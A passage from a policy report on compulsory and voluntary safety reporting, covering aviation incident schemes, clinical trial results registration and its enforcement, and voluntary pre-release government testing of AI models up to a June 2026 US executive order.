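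A size threshold can exempt such a firm. NHTSA's older reporting system does not require low-volume manufacturers to report injuries. Exemptions spare small firms a cost that may be large for them, but rest on the assumption that small firms pose small risks. Australia avoided part of the problem by covering health providers regardless of turnover, because even a small clinic holds sensitive records.

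NHTSA's 2021 order applies to companies of any size that the agency names. It can therefore cover a start-up with a handful of vehicles, but a newcomer has no duty to report until the agency learns of it and adds it to the list.

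## Keeping reports candid once they are compulsory: aviation

A serious road crash leaves evidence, so a regulator can often find out that a company failed to report one. Near misses in the air are harder to detect, so even a compulsory scheme depends on the candour of pilots and controllers who may fear punishment.

### The crash of TWA flight 514

On 1 December 1974 TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators blamed confusing air traffic terminology and an approach chart that showed the altitude limits poorly.

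Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told their company, which issued a cautionary notice to its own pilots (Jackman, *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years*, 2016). TWA's pilots never heard about it. No system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

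### Why a fine is not enough

Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, which the regulator would normally punish with a suspension that costs the pilot $10,000. If there is only a 5 per cent chance that anyone else will notice, staying silent costs the pilot $500 on average, compared with $10,000 for reporting the event. The regulator could also fine pilots who fail to report, but only when it discovers the event, so the fine would have to exceed $190,000 to make reporting cheaper.

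If the chance of discovery were 95 per cent, a fine of about $530 would be enough to make reporting the better choice. A compulsory scheme with ordinary fines therefore mainly adds reports of events that were likely to come to light anyway. If the regulator instead waives the suspension for anyone who reports, staying silent becomes the worse choice even when discovery is unlikely, so no fine is needed.

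Many pilots report mistakes out of professional duty, whatever the penalties, but others keep quiet for reasons that immunity does not address. In *Drawing the Line*, Hudson lists fear of looking unprofessional and reluctance to bring superiors unwelcome news, as well as fear of prosecution.

### How the American scheme works

After the TWA crash, the FAA wanted to collect safety reports from the whole industry. But it also punishes pilots who break the rules, and it recognised that this role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to a statement quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to run the scheme. The FAA funds it, and it began work as the Aviation Safety Reporting System on 15 April 1976.

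Anyone involved in aviation can send NASA a report. An analyst reads it and may call the reporter for missing details. NASA then removes anything that could identify the reporter and returns the part of the form with their name on it, stamped with the date. The reporter can then prove they filed a report, but NASA has no record of who they are. If a report reveals a hazard that needs attention, NASA alerts the organisation that can fix it. It also publishes anonymised reports in a database and a monthly newsletter.

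People who send reports to NASA get two kinds of legal protection. First, the FAA may not use a report as evidence against its sender unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of the mistake another way, for instance from a controller, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, accidents, crimes or a lack of competence, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years cannot use it. Like companies that share cybersecurity information, pilots get legal protection in return for a report they could have kept to themselves, but the pilots' protection has no expiry date.

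NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53 per cent of them, controllers sent 266 and mechanics sent 260. NASA issued 36 alerts that month.

The scheme has stayed voluntary for fifty years, partly because its confidentiality would make a duty to report almost impossible to enforce. The FAA could punish people for not reporting only if it knew who had reported, and NASA removes that information from its records. There is also little reason to compel reports while so many people submit them by choice. And American law already requires aircraft operators to report every accident and certain serious incidents to the accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, so the NASA scheme can concentrate on what those rules leave out.

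### Britain's compulsory scheme

Britain made reporting of serious incidents compulsory in 1976, the year the American scheme began. Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers, manufacturers and airport managers had to report any incident or defect that endangered an aircraft or anyone's safety, or would if left uncorrected. They normally had 96 hours to report, and could do so through their employer, which decided whether the event met the authority's criteria.

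Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, unlike the FAA, collected the reports itself. To keep people's trust, it promised not to prosecute accidental breaches that it learned of only through the scheme, except in cases of gross negligence. It could still act against someone's licence for safety reasons. A separate department processed the reports and kept names out of its database. If a reporter asked for confidentiality, the head of that department discussed the event with the reporter, made an anonymous record and destroyed the original report.

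This promise was only a statement of the authority's policy. According to GAIN Working Group E, a group of airline, union and government representatives, New Zealand's regulator found that such a policy had limits. It had decided to take enforcement action only for reckless behaviour, but the country's aviation law still made carelessness an offence. Officials thought this was why many people hesitated to report, and they wanted Parliament to change the law.

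Britain also still needed other channels alongside compulsory reporting. Since 1982 people have been able to send confidential reports to CHIRP, an independent programme. Paylor (2007) described compulsory reporting as the top layer of a multi-layered system that most of the people involved thought worked well.

### Denmark's protected reports

Danish pilots could report incidents voluntarily before 2001, but the law did not protect them from prosecution or keep their reports from the press. In 1997 freedom of information rules forced the aviation authority to disclose the contents of some reports. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996 (Christensen 2007, *Learning from Incidents*). Reporting was voluntary throughout, so a change in the legal duty to report cannot explain the fall.

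Air traffic controllers were also keeping quiet about losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. A controller who was partly at fault had good reason not to report one. In 2000 the head of the controllers' association explained the problem on national television. A parliamentary committee asked for details, and in 2001 Parliament unanimously passed a law that made reporting compulsory, confidential and free from punishment.

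Under the Danish law, a person who reports an event within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and disciplinary action for it. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report or breaching a reporter's confidentiality can lead to a fine. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps the protection only by reporting the same event (SKYbrary, *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, 2024). Anyone who thinks a colleague might report therefore has a strong reason to report too.

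| Danish reports | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| All reports by controllers | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year |
| Losses of separation reported by controllers | 15 in the previous year | 40 to 50 in the first year |
| Operational reports, mostly from pilots | Voluntary | Up by more than 75 per cent |

Controllers' reports rose 65-fold in total, but reports of losses of separation only about tripled. All 15 of the earlier reports had concerned losses of separation, so most of the increase came from less serious events that controllers had not reported before. If losses of separation were about as common in both years, controllers had previously reported roughly a third of them, a much larger share than the 65-fold rise suggests.

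The increase lasted. Denmark received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) credited the new system with a significant improvement over voluntary reporting. But Parliament introduced the duty, the confidentiality and the immunity together, so the counts cannot show how much each contributed. The fall in reporting after the 1997 disclosures suggests that confidentiality matters a great deal by itself.

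### Two channels in European law

An EU directive of June 2003 required every member state to set up a compulsory reporting system. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) lists the directive's faults: countries required reports of different events, people still feared repercussions for reporting, and countries did not have to offer a voluntary channel as well. The directive also did not specify what authorities should do with the information.

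The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* replaced the directive in November 2015. Pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other staff must report listed events that may pose a significant risk, such as near collisions, structural defects and the incapacitation of a crew member. They have 72 hours to tell their organisation, which has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. Each organisation and country must also run a voluntary reporting system for other events, for people outside the compulsory scheme, and for anything else a reporter considers a hazard. An organisation must pass on a voluntary report if the event may involve a safety risk.

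The same protections apply to both channels. Subject to national criminal law, governments may not start proceedings over an accidental breach that they know about only because someone reported it. Employers may not penalise the reporter or anyone else named in the report. National databases must not contain personal details. The regulation calls the aim a "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes but remain accountable for gross negligence and deliberate violations.

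| Scheme | Duty to report | Time limit | Main exceptions to protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, NASA scheme | None | 10 days, to have a penalty waived | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, lack of competence, recent earlier violation |
| Britain, early 2000s | Yes | 96 hours | Gross negligence |
| Denmark, from 2001 | Yes | 72 hours | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse |
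| European Union, from 2015 | Listed events only | 72 hours | Wilful misconduct, severe disregard of an obvious risk |

Governments have been slow to put the European protections into practice. Each country had to name a body to enforce them, but 11 had not done so, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020), and the Commission opened infringement cases. At a Commission workshop for the industry, only 4 of 31 participants knew that their country had such a body. Only 7 countries had any arrangement with prosecutors or courts about the use of safety reports. In a small company, colleagues can also sometimes tell from the events in an anonymous report who sent it.

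An aviation authority cannot always make promises on behalf of prosecutors. According to Moxon, a journalist for Flight International, a workshop of European officials concluded that unwarranted prosecutions of controllers created a "don't get caught" culture in which few people reported. The regulation still leaves criminal law to each country and does not stop injured people from suing.

### Making airlines' safety systems compulsory

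Because a report is useful only if someone acts on it, many airlines adopted safety management systems, similar to those used in offshore drilling. In 2007 the FAA began a pilot project that let American airlines develop such systems voluntarily. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, had already decided that countries should require them.

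On 12 February 2009 Colgan Air flight 3407 stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. Investigators found that the captain had responded wrongly to a stall warning. In August 2010 Congress passed an airline safety law, best known for increasing the experience required of co-pilots, in which it also directed the FAA to make safety management systems compulsory for airlines. As with the offshore drilling rule, a disaster increased political support for a general measure that officials were already working on, and nobody can be sure that the measure would have prevented the crash.

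Congress gave the FAA two years to finish the rule. The FAA proposed one in November 2010 but did not publish the final version until January 2015, about 29 months late. Airlines then had until March 2018, nine years after the crash, to comply fully.

The 2015 rule requires each airline to have a confidential system through which employees can report hazards. But the FAA did not make its existing voluntary programmes compulsory, although Congress had told it to consider including them in the rule. In one of these, the Aviation Safety Action Program, an airline's employees send reports to a committee of company, FAA and usually union representatives, which normally deals with honest mistakes without punishment.

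In April 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to charter, commuter and air tour operators and to some manufacturers. Congress had ordered the extension to manufacturers in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Existing charter operators have until May 2027 to comply.

A compulsory reporting channel may still attract few candid reports if employees do not trust it. Boeing already had a voluntary safety management system when an expert panel reviewed the company for the FAA in February 2024. Some employees the panel interviewed doubted that Boeing's reporting channels would protect them from retaliation.

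### Protecting reporters without excusing wrongdoing

Critics of immunity argue that it lets careless people escape punishment, and that fear of punishment makes people more careful. GAIN Working Group E quotes the American Law Institute's argument, in its Model Penal Code, that the prospect of punishment gives people "an additional motive to take care before acting". But it also quotes two legal scholars who argue that negligent people are unaware of the risk they are taking, so the threat of punishment may not deter them.

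That reply is too broad, because the threat of punishment can persuade people to check for risks before they act. But punishment can deter only if the authorities find out what happened. If nobody else would have noticed a mistake, authorities who grant immunity for reporting it give up a case they would probably never have had.

Immunity sacrifices more enforcement when the authorities would have discovered the mistake anyway. The EU limits this loss by barring government proceedings only for breaches that officials know about solely because of a report. The American waiver cancels the penalty even if the FAA learned of the violation independently. This gives pilots a stronger incentive to report, but it also gives up penalties the FAA could have imposed without the report. The five-year limit at least prevents the same pilot from using the waiver repeatedly.

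Although reporters are protected from punishment, Danish employers can retrain them, restrict their duties or remove them from the job if safety requires it. The head of incident investigation at Denmark's air traffic service wrote that gross negligence and substance abuse were extremely rare in aviation incidents, so the exceptions to this protection should affect few reporters. Deciding which cases count as gross negligence is hard. A common test is whether a colleague with similar training and experience could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, the fault probably lies in the procedures or the training.

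The EU regulation defines a reporter as an individual, so its protection for reporters covers people rather than companies. Organisations can face penalties if they fail to analyse reports or deal with the dangers they find. An airline therefore cannot excuse a known defect just because an employee reported it. Drafters who copied these rules for AI incident reporting would have to decide separately how much protection to give the developer.

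### What report counts can show

As with data breaches, the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. According to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), monthly reports from nearly 300 participants in its programme fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation thought that better safety and the end of winter weather might explain the fall, but so might people being less willing to report.

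Counts of reports are more informative alongside other evidence. In Denmark, reports of private aircraft entering a runway without permission rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. An official safety campaign on the problem in autumn 2002 may have encouraged people to report it. The later fall probably reflects a real improvement, because the total number of reports stayed high and the problem was concentrated at one airport with a complicated layout. Comparing reports with an independent record would be a stronger test. If radar showed 50 cases of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow, and controllers had reported 40 of them, the regulator would know that the reporting rate was 80 per cent.

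Across the EU, annual reports rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, faster than the Commission would have expected from the growth in air traffic. Most countries do not separate compulsory from voluntary reports in their databases, so it is hard to tell how much each kind contributed to the rise. The accident rate also fell, from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights. The Commission thought the regulation had probably helped, but could not separate its effect from those of other safety measures.

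More reports also mean more work for the people who read them. In the Commission's evaluation, national authorities complained that collecting and processing reports left little time for analysis. At an industry workshop, 23 of 25 representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports after they reached the authorities. Linda Connell, then director of NASA's reporting system, told InvestigateWest some years ago that its funding had been flat since 1997. Staff read every report within three days but fully processed only 20 per cent. People who never hear what happened to their reports may stop sending them, even if the law fully protects them. Denmark's air traffic service tried to prevent this by replying to each reporter twice, once when the report arrived and again when investigators finished with it.

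## Enforcing the duty: clinical trial registration

Failures to report are easier to detect in medical trials than in aviation. Once a trial is in a public registry, anyone can see that its results are overdue, whereas regulators can seldom tell when a pilot fails to report a near miss. American law has allowed fines for missing results since 2007, but by July 2026 the FDA had listed none. In the latest detailed count, most sponsors (the companies, universities or other bodies responsible for trials) missed the deadline.

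Registering a trial means publishing its existence, design and main outcome measure in an open database, ideally before the first patient joins. Registration was largely voluntary until 2005, when leading medical journals made it a condition of publication. Two years later, Congress required it for many trials and added a duty to report results.

### How unpublished trials mislead

Suppose a company runs six trials of a drug that does not work, each comparing 100 patients on the drug with 100 on a placebo. Across five of the trials, 220 of the 500 patients on the drug improve, compared with 230 of the 500 on placebo. In the sixth, by chance, 60 patients improve on the drug and 45 on placebo, a statistically significant difference. If the company publishes only that trial, doctors will read that the drug raises the improvement rate from 45 to 60 per cent. Across all six trials, the rates are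 45.8 per cent on placebo and 46.7 per cent on the drug.

The usual statistical test wrongly favours a useless drug in about one trial in 40, so a company that runs six trials of such a drug has a 14 per cent chance of at least one false success. If the company published only the successful trial, every statement in the article could still be accurate. With registration, readers would know that five other trials took place and could check whether the company had changed its main outcome measure after seeing the data, but they would not know what the other five trials found.

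In *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018) examined 101 trials of neuropsychiatric drugs that the 2007 law did not yet cover. All 72 trials with positive results were published without a misleading interpretation. Of the other 29, companies left 10 unpublished, and 7 were published with misleading interpretations. A doctor who took those 7 as positive would have counted 79 positive trials among the 91 published, or 87 per cent. Across all 101 trials, 72 were positive, or 71 per cent.

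### The 1997 law and the paroxetine suit

In 1997 Congress told the government to set up a registry for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, but set no specific penalty for sponsors who ignored the duty to register. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, launched the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in February 2000. It held nearly 13,000 studies by May 2005, according to Zarin, Bergeris and colleagues (2005), in *ClinicalTrials.gov; A Report to the Board of Scientific Counselors*. Public Citizen's *A Policy Study of Clinical Trial Registries and Results Databases* explains that registration was voluntary for trials the law did not cover, and that the site did not publish results.

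In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in the United States as Paxil. The FDA had not approved it for children, but doctors could legally prescribe it to them. The suit alleged that the company had run at least five studies in children and adolescents, published only one, and held back evidence that the drug did not work for depression in this age group and might increase suicidal thinking. New York relied on its general law against fraud because the company had no clear duty to publish.

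GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing but settled that August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online. Researchers later used the company's results database to show that its diabetes drug Avandia increased the risk of heart attacks. Public Citizen cites this finding as an argument for making results public.

Deborah Zarin, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, said in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that the public did not understand why registries mattered until the outcry over Paxil and Vioxx, a painkiller linked to heart attacks. Vioxx's manufacturer withdrew it at the end of September 2004. The journal editors had announced their rule earlier that month, so the withdrawal could not have prompted it, though it may have added to support for registration.

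### The journal editors' rule

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is a small group that includes the editors of *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. In September 2004 it announced that its members would refuse to publish unregistered trials. If a trial began enrolling patients on or after 1 July 2005, the sponsor had to register it before the first patient joined. Sponsors of trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register them. Bhatt (2008) recalls in *Registration of clinical trials* that companies and researchers at first feared registration would be burdensome and stifle competition.

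The editors required a registry with a non-profit owner and free public access. *The ICMJE and URM* notes that only ClinicalTrials.gov met their criteria in 2004, so a private rule depended on a government database. The government left enforcement to the editors. *ClinicalTrials.gov Scope Expanded* (Ripple, Tse and Zarin, 2005) told sponsors that only journal editors could decide whether an entry was good enough for publication.

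Between 20 May and 11 October 2005, dates on either side of the deadline, the number of trials registered at ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73 per cent, from 13,153 to 22,714, according to *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005). Companies registered 2,670 trials in that period, a little over a quarter of the increase. Registrations by universities rose most sharply before the deadline, according to Ganguli's *A Question of Quality*.

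The entries improved too. The share of industry trials that gave only a vague label instead of the drug's name fell from 10 to 2 per cent. But companies left the main outcome measure blank in 24 per cent of their new entries, so readers could not check whether it had changed later.

Part of the surge was a backlog of trials already under way. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found a similar peak in a Japanese registry in September 2005, after which registrations fell below 40 a month for about two and a half years. But ClinicalTrials.gov kept growing, even before the new statute. Zarin, Ide and colleagues (2007), in *Issues in the registration of clinical trials*, put its total at 36,249 in May 2007, nearly three times the figure two years earlier.

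### Why a few journals could compel an industry

Academic researchers need publications for their careers, and drug companies use articles in respected journals to persuade doctors. Because several leading journals adopted the rule together, an author rejected by one could not simply go to an equally prestigious rival. Enforcement was also easy, because an editor needed only to ask for a registration number and could reject an article without a hearing or a court case. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guideline on reporting trials, still calls for the registry's name, the trial's number and the date of registration.

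The rule was especially effective because sponsors had to register before they knew how a trial would turn out. The company in the example could not have predicted which of its six trials would succeed. If it had registered only one, it would have had a five in six chance of being unable to publish its success in a leading journal. It had to register all six to be sure it could publish whichever one succeeded.

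The same threat could not make sponsors report disappointing results. By the end of a trial the sponsor knows whether the drug failed, and if it did, the sponsor has little reason to fear losing the chance to publish. Someone with powers other than refusing publication therefore has to require the results.

Journals did not achieve full compliance even with the registration requirement. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* looked at 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Researchers registered only 64 per cent of these trials before starting them, although 69 per cent led to a journal article.

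### The 2007 statute and its final rule

The FDA Amendments Act of September 2007 covers most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices beyond the earliest stages of testing. A sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The sponsor must post the results within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome, though it can request a delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

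The penalties look severe. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* lists a public notice, a fine of up to $10,000 and the loss of federal grants. A sponsor that still has not reported 30 days after a formal notice can be fined up to $10,000 more for each further day. That daily figure had risen with inflation to $12,103 by 2019.

Sponsors and officials disagreed for years about which trials the statute covered. Congress had asked for detailed regulations within three years, but the Department of Health and Human Services did not publish its final rule until September 2016. The rule took effect in January 2017, and the first results due under it did not become overdue until January 2018, more than ten years after the statute passed. The Hospitalist reported in 2015 that the government had not enforced the duty while the rule was pending. The statute, like the cyber incident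 reporting law, contained no provision that would take effect if the rule was late.

### How many sponsors reported results

*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) covers trials that ended before the final rule. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre made the first count under the rule in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. DeVito and Goldacre updated that count in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*. The last row of the table comes from an internal analysis that the FDA published in April 2026.

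| Date of the data | Trials due to report | Results on time | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 13,327 | 13.4 per cent | 38.3 per cent |
| September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9 per cent | 63.8 per cent |
| January 2021 | 8,863 | 39.5 per cent | 68.8 per cent |
| Early 2026 | Not given | Not given | 70.4 per cent |

The improvement after 2013 is probably smaller than it looks, because the earliest study had to guess which trials the statute covered. A review of a sample suggested that 45 per cent of the industry-funded trials did not have to report. The final rule made covered trials much easier to identify.

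The deadline did influence sponsors. In the 2019 data, reporting rose sharply as the one-year limit approached, and the median sponsor took 424 days, only 59 days past the limit. The more serious problem is sponsors who never report. About 30 per cent of covered trials past their deadline still had no results in 2026.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Some may do so, but suppression by companies cannot explain the whole problem, because universities and the government have worse records. In the 2019 data, companies reported 50 per cent of their trials on time, other non-government sponsors 34 per cent and the US government 31 per cent, according to Fierce Biotech. More experienced sponsors also report on time more often. In 2021 the sponsors with the most registered trials reported 66.5 per cent on time, while those with 11 or fewer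 reported 19.4 per cent.

A university researcher with one trial may have no one to help with the paperwork. Stanford's medical school set up a central office and sent department chairs regular reports on overdue trials. In *2557 Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*, Patton, Basaca and Brown (2018) credit this approach with a dramatic improvement in compliance in 17 months. All three worked at the school, so their account is not independent.

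### Many reminders and no fines

The FDA starts with an informal warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor does not respond adequately, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem before it risks a fine. As of April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. In July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* showed no fine against any of the eight recipients. The agency sent two more noncompliance letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

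In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. By then it had issued about one formal notice for every 375 trials that seemed overdue. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

The FDA said in 2018 that its goal was "to achieve voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action". There is a case for this approach. Patients and doctors need trial results more than the government needs money from fines, and the FDA's list shows a response letter for six of the eight formal notices. The agency can also concentrate its staff on high-risk trials and repeat offenders.

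But sponsors can learn from this pattern that waiting is safe. Most will never receive a formal notice, and those that do can expect to avoid a fine if they report within 30 days. The student-led campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and impose fines. The agency published the pre-notices but would not commit to fines, citing its discretion (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

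### Europe's record

The European Union also required sponsors to report results within a year, at first through a 2012 guideline. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* that sponsors had reported results for only 49.5 per cent of the 7,274 trials whose results were due. The register contained so many errors that even regulators might not have been able to tell who was complying.

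A regulation that took effect in 2022 created a new registry and a firmer legal duty. Till Bruckner, founder of the campaign group TranspariMED, led a study of the first 234 trials due to report there. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had published no substantive results for the other 98 (Bruckner, in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*). The on-time rate of just under 50 per cent was higher than in the American data, though the European sample is small and early.

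The study also found 47 European reports that were almost worthless because they left out the number of participants, some of the main outcomes, or both. As with REACH dossiers, regulators had accepted submissions without checking their quality. American officials review results before posting them, which costs up to $14.5 million a year, according to TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results*.

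National regulators can now fine sponsors. Maximum fines in seven large EU countries run as high as €250,000, but only for trials that started after January 2022 (Health Action International, *Clinical Trial Regulation in Europe*, 2022). In 2026 Bruckner was still asking when the first fine would come. Divided responsibility may be one reason for the delay. National authorities supervise trials, the European Commission oversees the regulation and the European Medicines Agency runs the registry. In a letter to campaigners, *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), the agency said it had begun emailing reminders and that national regulators could now track overdue results in their own countries.

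Even mild measures such as reminders may help. TranspariMED asked regulators in ten EU countries what they were doing about missing results. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, it called the efforts of regulators that contacted late sponsors "remarkably successful" but found four agencies doing little or nothing. A weakly enforced legal duty may also work better than none. A study of research on medicines already on the market found that reporting was particularly poor where regulators only recommended it (BMJ Group's *Better adherence is required for greater research transparency, say researchers* (2026)).

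### Public league tables

The FDA does not publish a full list of sponsors with overdue trial results, so a team at the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science has published one since 2018. Its website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists every overdue American trial, ranks sponsors and estimates the fines the government could have imposed.

The ranking has not made American sponsors report results on time more often. The on-time reporting rate stopped improving in July 2018, a few months after the site opened, and was slightly lower in 2021 than in 2019. The share of trials with results reported at all, whether on time or late, rose by five percentage points between those years, but sponsors also had more time to report overdue results from old trials.

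Publicity seems to work better when someone with authority uses it. A British parliamentary committee used public figures on missing results to press universities to improve. By May 2021, leading British universities and other non-commercial sponsors had reported results for 94 per cent of their trials with results due on the older European register, compared with 55 per cent for leading non-commercial sponsors across Europe. British regulators and funders were also pressing universities, so the comparison does not isolate the committee's effect.

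### Why sponsors registered trials but withheld results

DeVito and Goldacre measured compliance with five parts of the American law in January 2021, which lets us compare duties that fall on the same sponsors.

| Duty | Trials assessed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the trial's protocol and analysis plan with its results | 5,449 | 99.1 per cent |
| Register within 21 days of enrolling the first participant | 27,645 | 88.4 per cent |
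| Check the registry entry every year | 16,709 | 75.6 per cent |
| Request any delay before the results are due | 1,354 | 66.0 per cent |
| Post results within a year | 8,863 | 39.5 per cent |

Sponsors complied most when someone checked before giving them something they wanted. Registry staff review results before posting them, so they can catch a missing document. Journals ask for a registration number before they publish. But a sponsor that does not submit results usually loses nothing unless the FDA acts. The same contrast appears in Europe, where sponsors need official permission to start a trial and apply for it through the registry. STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results* reported that more than 99 per cent of the expected registration data was present for the 234 trials due.

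The American registration figure is somewhat too high, because the data leave out trials that nobody registered. Registering a trial is also much less work than preparing its results, so enforcement is not the only reason for the gap between 88.4 and 39.5 per cent.

Zou and colleagues provide a better test because they looked at whether companies reported results when they wanted FDA approval. They found 41 trials that supported approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs and fell under the 2007 law. Companies had registered all 41 and reported their results, most within 30 days of the drug's approval. A company must certify that it has met the registry requirements when it applies for approval, so the FDA can raise missing information before it decides whether the drug can be sold. The sample is small and leaves out drugs that never reached the market, whose sponsors had less reason to report. University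 researchers often have no product to license, but many depend on federal grants, which the 2007 law already allows the government to withhold when results are overdue.

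## How voluntary access to AI models before release has worked

Clinical trials have registries, but no government publishes a list of the AI models its testers should see before release, or of those they have seen. This makes it harder to use the measures that worked for the chemical testing Challenge, such as coverage, lateness and withdrawals. Companies, officials and reporters have still disclosed enough for a partial assessment.

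As of December 2026, a developer can offer an unreleased model to CAISI under an individual agreement, to a group of federal officials under a White House framework, or to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Six companies have also promised to hire outside auditors. Neither US nor British national law requires a developer to give any of these testers a model before release.

### From pledges to testing agreements

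In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with the help of independent experts, but not that they would let a government do the testing. Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to a White House statement reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

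In November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain set up its institute at about the same time. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks and at what point they would consider a risk intolerable. Four more signed later.

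CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published a report on each. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

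### Audits of the pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023 to score what 16 companies had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

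These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. The average is also a poor guide to the leading developers, because several signatories do not build frontier models. But a government that wants to rely on a promise needs some way to check it, and for most companies the public record did not provide one.

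The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. Later that year METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with a published framework, out of the 20 that had signed by then.

Some safety information also came late. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 and published a safety report on it only weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Both sides could claim to be right because the Seoul text set no deadline for reporting on an individual model.

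### The executive order of June 2026

In spring 2026 the White House planned to make pre-release testing more formal. Some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. Lennett attributes this to an overnight campaign by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser.

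The draft already ruled out licensing, so the main dispute was about how long the government would have access to a model. The draft would have let developers give it access for up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed text nearly identical to the leaked draft.

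The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified process for testing how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. These partners get early access partly so they can strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.

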